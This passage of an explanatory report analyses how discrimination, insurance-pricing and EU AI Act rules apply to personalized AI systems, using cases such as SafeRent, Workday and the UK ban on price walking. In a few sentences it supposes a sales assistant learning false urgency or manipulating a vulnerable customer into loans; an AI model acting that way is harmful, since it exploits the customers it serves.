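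The tenant-screening company SafeRent has faced a similar claim. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment with a housing voucher, which pays much of a low-income tenant's rent. The landlord turned her down because of a low SafeRent score, although she had a long record of paying on time. She and others argued that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored the voucher. SafeRent said that landlords made the decisions. The judge let the claims against it go ahead, and in 2024 it settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. The settlement set no precedent, but it required SafeRent to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated the score.

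In both cases, the software company produced something close to the decision. A provider whose general-purpose model only writes the wording of a retailer's offer is in a much stronger position. Lin's argument also depends on employment statutes that mention agents. For Ben's heater, the retailer remains the obvious defendant. In employment, a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

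### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That August, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, removed disparate impact from its manual for examiners, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further on April 22, 2026, when it issued a credit rule that deletes the "effects test" and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate impact, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on July 21. On August 7, the FTC announced that it would not bring disparate-impact claims in any context.

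The FTC makes a serious argument that agencies can choose whom to accuse, because almost every rule affects some groups more than others. It adds that gaps between groups often come from causes outside the company, and that a business's only safe course is to adjust its results until the groups match, which means making decisions by race. The FTC also objects to how agencies measure gaps when they have no data on race. Agencies often guess each person's race from surname and address, and the guesses are less accurate for minorities.

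The worry about racial balancing is strongest where a benefit is scarce, as with a job, because giving it to one person means refusing it to another. It is much weaker for a safety warning, which an assistant can give to everyone. The executive order also overstates the law when it describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of guilt. Lin, for example, dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because he had not identified a specific practice that caused a disparity. The FTC trusts courts to detect discriminatory motives hidden behind excuses, but a model has no motive for courts to detect.

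Workers can still sue over disparate impact even if agencies stop enforcing the rule, because it is written into Title VII and agencies cannot repeal a statute. The Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 on whether that part of Title VII is constitutional, though courts have the final say. The FTC cites the opinion for the view that the government may not push employers into decisions motivated by race.

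| Field | Main federal law | Disparate impact in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Title VII | Still in the statute, and workers can sue |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court accepted it in 2015, and tenants can sue |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Excluded by the new rule, which is under challenge in court |
| Shopping | Section 1981, for race | Not covered |

The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued over the credit rule on October 29, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the case for the plaintiffs' side. A separate suit is pending in Washington, D.C., according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Lenders have reason to keep testing their models because many states still recognize disparate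 impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

State law could also help a shopper like Ben, depending on where he lives. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that apply disparate impact to businesses open to the public, as well as to employers, landlords and lenders. California's main civil rights law for businesses covers nearly every shop but generally requires proof of intentional discrimination.

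Colorado went further than any other state and then pulled back. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intended or not, in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The legislature postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops that duty and relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavorable ones and giving people a chance to have a human review them. Neither law would apply to the price of a product such as a heater.

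### When equal treatment is not enough

An assistant can break the law even if it gives everyone the same answer. For example, a blind customer never gets the bedroom warning if it appears only in a picture. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires shops to make reasonable modifications for disabled customers and to communicate with them effectively, unless doing so would fundamentally change the service or cost too much. American courts disagree about whether the Act covers a website with no physical store. UK service providers have to plan adjustments before any particular customer asks. EU law requires employers to accommodate disabled workers, and since June 2025 it has required most online shops to be accessible.

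The duty matters in hiring too. Mobley alleges that some employers made him take a personality test on which people with depression tend to do worse. Giving every applicant the same test is not a defense if the test screens out disabled people and has little to do with the job.

Personalization is therefore often the best way to meet the duty, and identical output is the wrong standard. An assistant could remember that a customer uses a screen reader and describe every picture, or give short, numbered steps to someone with a cognitive disability. But the important information should stay the same. If the short version omits the instruction to keep the heater away from bedding, the customer has received a worse service, even if the retailer meant well.

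A system needs some information about the customer to adapt its answers in this way, and the retailer could use the same information against him. For example, a note that he has trouble reading contracts would help an assistant explain a contract to him, but also persuade him to sign a bad one. The retailer can reduce this risk by storing only what the customer asked for, such as "use short sentences", without a diagnosis, and by keeping that note away from the programs that set prices and choose sales pitches.

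## What may an insurer use to set an individual premium?

Unlike the retailer selling Ben a heater, an insurer usually needs a reason to charge one customer more than another, because insurance law starts from the idea that a premium should reflect the customer's risk. Insurers have priced by personal traits since the eighteenth century, when London's Equitable Society began setting life insurance premiums by age, and legislators have long restricted which traits they may use. In 1884, Massachusetts barred life insurers from charging Black customers more than white ones. Insurance law is probably the oldest body of law on individual prices, and its central dispute is over which differences between customers count as risk.

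In the US, the states regulate insurance, and most prohibit premiums that are excessive, inadequate or "unfairly discriminatory". Traditionally, premiums are unfairly discriminatory if they differ between customers who cost the same to insure.

### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

A premium is actuarially fair if it equals the claims the insurer expects to pay for that customer. A driver with a 5 percent chance of an $8,000 crash each year should pay $400, and a driver with a 10 percent chance should pay $800. Insurers then add their running costs and a profit.

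Supporters argue that people should pay for the risks they bring, and that lower premiums reward careful driving. Another, more practical argument is that if both drivers paid the average of $600, the safer one might go without insurance. The insurer would then have to charge the riskier driver $800 anyway.

Solidarity means sharing the cost of bad luck among people with different risks. US health insurers, for example, generally may not charge someone more because of an existing illness. The case for solidarity is strongest when people can't control the risk and can't do without the insurance. It works best when everyone has to buy insurance or the government subsidizes it, because low-risk customers then have less reason to leave.

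Better prediction sharpens the conflict between pricing individual risk and sharing losses. An insurer cannot observe a driver's own chance of crashing, so it uses the average for similar drivers. An AI model can compare people on hundreds of details and divide them into ever smaller groups. If it could predict perfectly, each person would pay for exactly their own future losses, and customers would no longer share losses. The EU AI Act classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk.

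### A $130 penalty for staying

Suppose Anna and Ben buy car insurance from the same company, which expects each of them to cost it $500 a year in claims and running costs. The company's model predicts that Anna will switch if she finds a better price and that Ben will probably stay, so the company charges Anna $520 and Ben $650. Actuarial fairness can't justify the $130 gap, because it reflects their predicted willingness to switch.

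Insurers call it price optimization when they adjust premiums according to how customers are likely to react to the price. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, found in *General insurance pricing practices* that most insurers it studied built prices from expected claims, the firm's costs, and a margin determined for individual consumers. Ben's margin is $150 and Anna's is $20.

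American regulators took up the practice in 2015 through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of state regulators that drafts rules for states to adopt. Mondaq's *Price optimization update* summarizes its white paper, which recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same cover. It named four things that insurers should not use in setting rates:

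- how demand responds to price
- a customer's tendency to shop around
- adjustments meant to keep an individual customer
- a customer's tendency to ask questions or complain

In January 2016, Missouri joined other states in barring insurers from using price optimization. Insurance Journal's *Missouri Joins Other States in Barring Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization* (2016) gives the example of an insurer that could raise a customer's premium again because the customer did not complain about an earlier increase.

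The American Academy of Actuaries (2015) objected that the white paper seemed to rule out any use of price sensitivity while still allowing some adjustments to keep customers. The American Academy of Actuaries (2016) said that many of the regulators involved would accept an analysis of how a group responds to price, as long as it did not rely on individual policyholders' characteristics. That distinction was workable when a group meant all drivers in a county, but it means much less if a model can put Ben in a group of 12 people who shop exactly as he does.

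### What happened when the UK banned the loyalty penalty

The UK banned price walking, a result of price optimization in which firms identify customers who are likely to renew and raise their prices each year. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) found that firms were doing this. In 2018, six million home and motor policyholders paid high prices, and they would have saved £1.2 billion in total, or about £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk.

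Since January 1, 2022, an insurer may not charge a renewing home or motor customer more than it would charge an equivalent new one. The FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* requires the insurer to calculate the new-customer price as if the customer had come through the same channel as before, such as a price comparison site. That calculation must include any cash discount or shopping voucher the insurer gives new customers, but not a free toy. Insurers may still use new information about a customer's risk, and may charge renewing customers less.

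Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared average prices before and after the ban:

| Policy | New customers, 2019–2021 | Existing customers, 2019–2021 | New customers, 2022–early 2024 | Existing customers, 2022–early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £176.64 | £272.02 | £222.36 | £271.53 |
| Motor | £458.24 | £437.48 | £569.38 | £460.19 |

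In home insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices roughly halved, mainly because new customers lost their cheap deals. Existing customers paid about the same as before, which was a saving in real terms because inflation was high. In motor insurance, the gap grew, which the FCA counts as a success because existing customers are lower risks on average and should have been paying much less than new ones already. Insurers' expected profit margins support this reading. Before the change, margins rose steeply the longer a customer stayed, and afterwards they rose much less.

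To separate the ban's effect from inflation, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies where firms had practiced price walking with groups where they had not. They estimated that the ban lowered the average motor premium by £6.63, a little over 1 percent, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. They found no significant effect on home premiums. The evaluators work for the regulator that imposed the ban, but their central estimate of the savings, £1.6 billion, all in motor insurance, is well below the regulator's original forecast of £4.2 billion over ten years. They also could not tell from the data whether the people who gained were vulnerable customers or wealthy ones who had never bothered to switch.

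The ban would not necessarily help Ben. It limits his price to what the insurer would charge a new customer just like him, so if that customer would pay $650, the insurer may charge Ben $650 too. *FCA says it is not limiting margin and profit in insurance pricing* (Thomas, 2021) reports that the FCA has confirmed that firms may set different margins for different groups of new customers. Competition should make it difficult to charge new customers $650, because few people comparing quotes would choose that price. But a firm can attract new customers with a fresh brand, raise that brand's prices for everyone once it has enough customers, and then repeat the process with another brand. Chan and colleagues describe this as a possible way of avoiding the rules and say that regulators have to judge each case on its facts.

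### True differences that insurers may not use

The law forbids insurers to charge for some real differences in risk. Until 2012, an exception in an EU directive allowed member countries to let insurers charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics showed different risks. In March 2011, after a challenge by the Belgian consumer organization Test-Achats, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled the exception invalid from December 21, 2012. The Court did not dispute that young men crash more often, but it found that an exception with no end date could defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment for men and women.

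The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for workplace pensions in 1978. Los Angeles had made women in its water and power department contribute almost 15 percent more than men because women live longer on average. The Court found this unlawful, partly because many women do not live as long as the average man. The law is different for private insurance, and most states still let car insurers use sex to set premiums, although California has barred this since 2019.

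The European ruling changed what insurers could ask about, but men in the UK still paid more for car insurance on average. In early 2017 the price comparison site Confused.com put the gap at about £100, wider than before the ruling. Men tend to drive more miles and choose more powerful cars, so the gap doesn't prove that insurers evaded the ruling. European Commission guidelines expressly allow insurers to charge more for a large engine, even though more men than women have one, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right.

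This suggests a test for proxies. If drivers with large engines have more crashes even among men, engine size helps predict crashes in a way that the driver's sex doesn't explain. If a brand of shampoo predicts crashes across all drivers but not among men or among women, it is only a proxy for sex. An insurer can run this test only if it knows its customers' sex, and UK insurers say they don't have the equivalent data for ethnicity.

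### Does a postcode stand in for ethnicity?

In 2022, the charity Citizens Advice reported an "ethnicity penalty" in English car insurance. Among 18,000 people who sought its debt advice, people of color paid £250 a year more on average than white people. The charity also commissioned 649 mystery shops, in which invented customers with mostly identical details requested quotes from eight postcodes. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where most residents were people of color. Crime, deprivation, traffic accidents and population density did not explain the gap.

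Insurers replied that they never use ethnicity. The Association of British Insurers said that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if all other factors match (Shaw, 2023, *Worrying link between ethnicity and insurance costs persists*). This is a good answer to a charge of direct discrimination, but Citizens Advice had pointed out that everyone in those postcodes pays more. The charity was concerned about indirect discrimination, which insurers can justify only if the higher prices are a fair response to higher risk.

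The FCA could test this because it had insurers' own figures. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analyzed 6.1 million policies and matched each to the ethnic makeup of its neighborhood. In Luton, where 43 percent of residents belong to ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627. The raw difference linked to ethnicity was almost £300, but it fell to £28 once the researchers accounted for expected claims, age, urban location and other factors. Luton had one of the largest remaining gaps.

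These results are much stronger evidence than the mystery shops, which could not take claims into account. Their main weakness is that the researchers measured risk by the insurers' own predictions. If a model overestimates claims in Luton, the resulting overcharge counts as risk and is left out of the £28. The researchers wanted to repeat the analysis with actual claims, but 53 percent of those figures were missing or zero. They found that average predicted and actual claims followed broadly the same pattern across neighborhoods, which makes a large hidden overcharge less likely. The data also underrepresented areas with many minority residents.

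Writing as the FCA's director of competition in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds concludes that the way to lower premiums in these areas is to reduce the cost of claims. That follows if the predictions are sound. But even an accurate premium makes people pay for the crime and traffic around them, and a supporter of solidarity could object to that without disputing the model's accuracy.

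The same study found a larger unexplained difference by age, a factor UK law lets insurers use if the price reflects risk. After the same adjustments, drivers aged 31 to 65 paid about 13 percent (more than £130) less than those aged 17 to 24. Either the insurers' predictions leave out some of young drivers' risk, or young drivers pay higher margins.

### Colorado's test for proxies

Colorado tries to separate legitimate risk factors from proxies by looking at results. Its 2021 law covers insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping patterns and records of how someone drives, and models built on it. Under the law, a practice is unfair discrimination if it correlates with a characteristic such as race, if it has a disproportionately negative outcome for a group defined by that characteristic, and if that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the insurer's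 losses and costs.

Suppose a shopping-pattern score raises one ethnic group's average premium by 12 percent, and that group's claims are 7 percent higher. The insurer could probably defend 7 percentage points of the increase as reflecting risk, but would have to explain the other 5. This standard is stricter than a ban on using race, because an insurer can violate it without knowing anyone's race, but less strict than requiring equal premiums.

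Colorado first applied its governance rules to life insurers in 2023. The state's Division of Insurance extended them to car insurance and health benefit plans in *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). Insurers must document how they design, use and monitor the models the rules cover, and car and health insurers had to comply fully by July 1, 2026, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society.

The rules on testing have taken longer. A 2023 draft would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, and to investigate further if approval rates differed by at least five percentage points or premiums by at least 5 percent. Insurers would have depended on the kind of guesswork that the FTC criticizes. In September 2025, Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) still advised companies to watch for the state's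 guidance on tests. Until a state specifies the test, an insurer can have a committee, a policy and full records without anyone knowing whether its premiums are fair.

### The NAIC asks insurers what they use

Other states rely mainly on a 2023 NAIC model bulletin, which applies only in states that adopt it. The bulletin states that existing insurance law covers decisions made with AI, and that insurers should keep a written program for managing it. Insurers should also check the systems they buy, so they can't pass responsibility for a discriminatory premium to the company that built the model.

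In May 2025, an NAIC working group asked for views on drafting a model law on AI, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*. The group has also developed a questionnaire that regulators can use to examine insurers, which twelve states began testing in March 2026. Regulators first ask how much AI a company uses, and can then ask about governance, particular models and data.

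A trade group for life insurers wanted the NAIC's AI evaluation tool to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. According to minutes published by the NAIC (2026), the working group refused because such systems still influence the people who decide. That was sensible, since an insurer could otherwise escape scrutiny by having an employee click "approve". The tool would not create new legal duties. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported in the summer that company surveys would run until September 30 and that regulators planned to seek comments on a new version that month.

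### Why do pricing laws exempt insurers?

New York's disclosure law exempts insurers, and so does the state's pending ban on surveillance pricing, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act*. Without an exemption, the ban would cover almost every car insurance quote, and a 19-year-old with two crashes would have to pay the same as a careful 50-year-old. A state regulator can also already examine insurers' rates, and a second set of rules might contradict the existing rules.

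These reasons justify exempting prices based on risk, but New York's bill exempts any company regulated under insurance law. The ban therefore wouldn't cover Ben's extra $130, even though it has nothing to do with risk. He would have to rely on the general rule against unfairly discriminatory premiums, and on a regulator willing to apply it to price optimization. A narrower exemption could cover only the price differences that an insurer can trace to expected claims or costs.

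### Could the same rules work for a retailer?

Most US states make car and home insurers file the factors they use and the weight they give each one. A regulator can then recalculate a customer's premium and ask why a factor, such as a record of complaints, affects it. A retailer could keep a similar list for its pricing program. Such a list would work less well for the assistant's advice, because a language model has no list of factors to file and its answers change with every conversation.

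The duty to justify a price difference by a difference in cost is harder to apply outside insurance. It would suit a delivery surcharge, but a shop's prices generally don't have to follow its costs. If the duty covered every sale, it would also stop a shop from discounting a heater for someone who can't afford the normal price. It makes more sense where the law already requires a justification, as it does for indirect discrimination.

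Responsibility could be divided as it is under the UK renewal rules, where a broker that sets part of a price is responsible for that part. If Google's AI chose which customers received a retailer's discount, Google would be responsible for that choice and the retailer for the size of the discount.

Outcome tests are the easiest part to copy. UK insurers have to report prices by how long customers have stayed, and a senior manager must confirm each year that the firm complies or explain why it can't. None of this requires the regulator to understand the pricing model. A retailer could report its average margin for new and returning customers, or how often its assistant gives each group the bedroom warning.

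But an insurer eventually finds out how much its customers claimed, and can compare that with what it predicted and charged. The retailer has no such figure for most of what its assistant does. If the assistant gives returning customers fewer warnings than new ones, the retailer has no claims record to check whether they needed fewer.

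## What does the EU AI Act require of personalized systems?

The EU AI Act of 2024 has no special rules for personalization. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for AI systems with certain listed uses, which it calls high-risk, and sets few requirements for other systems. A life insurer that sets premiums with AI will have to keep logs, monitor the system and assess whom it might harm. The retailer that charged Ben $95 for his heater mostly has to make sure he knows he is talking to an AI system.

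The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, and their main effect is to delay the high-risk rules. Companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow, and the law presumes that a company following a published standard complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The main dates are now:

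| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | February 2, 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
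| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

A listed system already on the market by December 2, 2027 also stays exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. According to the law firm Cooley, one lawful sale is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. An insurer could start using a pricing system in November 2027 and keep it for years without taking on the new duties. It is unclear what counts as a significant design change for a system with memory. Storing more notes about customers probably doesn't count, even though it can change what each customer gets. Replacing the underlying model probably does, and companies replace models so often that many would soon lose the exemption.

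### When is a sales pitch prohibited?

Article 5 contains two bans that could apply to a personalized sales pitch. The first is on manipulation. It has four conditions in the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the changes marked:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
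- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it applies only when there is materially distorted behavior and significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique.

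These bans suit personalization better than the consumer law described earlier in one respect. They refer to the behavior of "a person", not of the average consumer, so a company should not be able to defend itself by showing that the pitch would have failed on everyone else. But the harm threshold excludes most shopping. If the assistant uses a low-stock message to sell Ben a heater he doesn't need, he loses $95, which few people would call significant harm. An assistant that talks a customer with dementia into a series of expensive loans is much more likely to meet the threshold.

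Small losses might add up under the manipulation ban, because it covers harm to a "group of persons". An authority could argue that a loss of $15 for each of 100,000 customers, or $1.5 million in total, is significant harm. That argument is harder to make under the vulnerability ban, which mentions only harm to "that person or another person", even though vulnerable customers need more protection.

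The Commission published guidelines on the bans in 2025. Under these guidelines, psychological and financial harm count as well as physical injury, and it matters how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is. A system can also be manipulative without anyone intending it, for instance because it picked up the technique in training. A sales assistant may learn to use false urgency because it works, even if nobody at the retailer asked for it. The guidelines place loneliness outside the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities because it can affect people in any social or economic situation, but manipulating a lonely person could still violate the ban on manipulation.

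A separate ban on social scoring could apply to some personalized prices. It covers systems that rate people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a context unrelated to where the data came from. A life insurer could violate the ban by raising someone's premium because of unrelated spending data from a bank. A retailer that charges Ben more because of what he bought in the same shop has a better defense, because the data come from the same context.

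A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Which personalized systems are high-risk?

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, and essential services such as credit. A system for screening job applicants, like Workday's, would normally be on the list. The list is exhaustive, and what counts is the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Having an employee approve each decision does not take a system off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains where it would draw the line for credit and insurance:

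| Field | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Scoring people for loans, mortgages, housing, electricity or phone contracts | Separate systems that only set the price of credit; personalized marketing; fraud detection; scoring for premium credit cards or travel loans |
| Insurance | Assessing risk or setting premiums in life and health insurance, including private long-term care | Car and home insurance; handling claims; designing new products |

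Annex III does not list retail prices, product rankings or shopping advice. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes them as a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach. The Commission planned to adopt their final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

The exception for credit pricing could be important. Suppose one system scores Ben as a safe borrower and a separate system sets his interest rate. The pricing system adds two percentage points because his history suggests he won't compare offers, which costs him about €200 in the first year of a €10,000 loan. Under the draft, the pricing system is not high-risk, even if it uses the credit score. If the bank combines scoring and pricing in one process, the whole system is high-risk.

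The Commission also wants to stop companies from splitting a system to avoid the rules. Under the draft, parts that jointly influence a decision about an individual, including AI agents that work together, count as one system. It is unclear how this fits with the exception for separate pricing tools.

The draft also leaves out assistants that help people fill in a credit application but take no part in the formal assessment, even if they explain how particular answers affect the chance of approval. If a personalized assistant coached Anna well and Ben badly, Ben would submit a worse application, even though the scoring system would treat their answers consistently.

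The Act singles out life and health insurance because AI systems used there can seriously affect people's livelihood and health. A similar argument applies to car insurance, which drivers in the EU must have and many need to get to work. Yet a car insurer's system falls outside the high-risk category, whether it raises Ben's premium because of his risk or because he rarely switches insurers. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

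Whether a system that infers customers' emotions is high-risk also depends on the data it uses. Systems that infer emotions from biometric data are high-risk, and the draft counts the way someone types as biometric data, but not the words they type. An assistant that infers from the words in Ben's messages that he is anxious is therefore not high-risk on that ground. If it inferred this from the way he typed or from his voice, it would be high-risk, and the company using it would have to tell him that it was using such a system.

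### Profiling rules out the exemption

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. It does not apply to systems that profile people.

In the Commission's example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions might qualify for an exemption, but not if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves a prediction or judgment about someone. Personalizing a loan or a life insurance premium almost always involves one, so these systems will rarely qualify.

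Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk. The retailer's assistant may profile Ben constantly, but the retailer doesn't need an exemption because Annex III does not list selling heaters.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, but they must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Cooley reports that lawmakers kept it in a simpler form, so authorities can still see who is claiming an exemption. Authorities can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

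### What is left for the shopping assistant?

Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. Neither duty would require them to tell Ben that the assistant had tailored its answer to him, or that Anna had paid $80.

The retailer may owe these duties. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that commissions an assistant and puts its own brand on it could therefore be a provider as well as a deployer, even if another company built the whole system.

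The missing safety warning does not make the assistant high-risk either. Under the Act, an AI system can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, but an assistant on a shop's website is not a component of the heater. Compensation for a fire would depend on other laws, such as those on defective products.

The amendments also determine who supervises the assistant. If the retailer uses an agent that Google built on Google's own model, the AI Office (part of the Commission) supervises Google and a national authority supervises the retailer, so investigating one conversation might require both authorities. The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems, explain them and preserve data. Amazon's shopping assistant would fall under the AI Office alone, because Amazon is both provider and deployer and its EU store is a very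 large online platform under the Digital Services Act.

### Looking for bias with sensitive data

Suppose an insurer sets each customer's life insurance premium with a system it bought from a software company. Article 9 requires the software company, as the provider, to manage the system's risks throughout its life, including those from foreseeable misuse. Article 10 requires it to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for. It must also check the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on any it finds.

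Checking for ethnic bias is hard without knowing people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing such sensitive data. The original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process these data to look for bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, so even the heater retailer could use it. A company may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. It must also pseudonymize the data, restrict access to them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

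This permits the retailer to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment does not oblige anyone to do so. A retailer that suspects it has been overcharging a minority has a reason not to check.

Two of the conditions are also awkward for personalized systems. If a company deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect it again to check the next version. And no other party may have access to the data, so the insurer can't send its customers' ethnicity data to the software company and ask it to find the problem. The insurer would have to run the test itself, with the software company's help.

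### Logs, learning and planned changes

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be very short for a 30-year life insurance policy. The Act specifies what logs must contain only for some biometric systems, so it is uncertain whether an insurer's log would include the stored information that shaped Ben's premium.

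If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Suppose the insurer's system overestimates the risk in Ben's district. It quotes high premiums there, few people buy, and the insurer gets too few claims records to discover the mistake.

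Memory may not count as learning, because a chatbot can store notes about its users without changing the model. But one of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That seems broad enough to include memory.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. For credit and insurance systems, the provider does this without an outside inspector. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

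For example, the software company could state that its system will use new claims each month to recalculate the weights of the same 30 factors. The monthly updates would then not need a new assessment, but adding shopping history as a thirty-first factor probably would.

It is unclear how broad such a plan may be. If it could say only that "the system adapts to each customer," it would cover almost any change. A better plan would set limits, such as not letting stored history move anyone's premium by more than 10 percent. The Act supports requiring such limits, because the provider must also document how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

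### What the insurer has to do

The insurer, as the deployer, has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, and make sure any data it supplies are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell Anna and Ben that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

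Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The deployer must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. Since July 2026, it may reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment. The AI Office will provide a questionnaire template.

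An assessment organized by groups can miss arbitrary differences between individuals, like most of those in Priest's complaint experiment. An insurer with similar results could fill in the questionnaire carefully without noticing these differences.

Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the system after selling it. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin. Providers must also report serious incidents, including violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory premium could count even though nobody was injured. But the insurer holds the customers' histories, so the software company will learn little unless the insurer shares what it sees.

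### When does a deployer become a provider?

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company could easily do the last of these by accident. Suppose a bank licenses a general chatbot and uses the system prompt to tell it to rate loan applicants. Even though the bank didn't train the model, it has probably become the provider of a credit-scoring system, with all of a provider's duties.

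The chatbot's developer then has to help. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes providing documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for tests. Authorities can now fine a developer that refuses. But the developer doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

A sentence in the developer's terms could therefore leave the bank with the duties but without the access it needs to meet them. This is fair to a developer that never wanted to be involved in credit. A bank in that position should probably use a different system.

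### Can tests before sale cover a system that adapts?

The Act requires a high-risk system to comply before it goes on the market. People disagree about whether tests can show that a system complies if it will treat every customer differently.

Such tests can find faults before customers do, because the way a system adapts can be fixed even if its outputs vary. The insurer's system applies the same method to everyone, so the software company can run it on thousands of invented applicants, change one fact at a time, and set limits on what it may learn later. The Act also lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, normally for up to six months and with the participants' consent.

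The argument against this is that a personalized system will respond to information that does not exist yet. Cha's objection to offline evaluation applies here too. The studies by Wang and Balepur give the argument some support, because real users encountered answers and flaws that tests without users had missed. Feedback loops may take years to develop.

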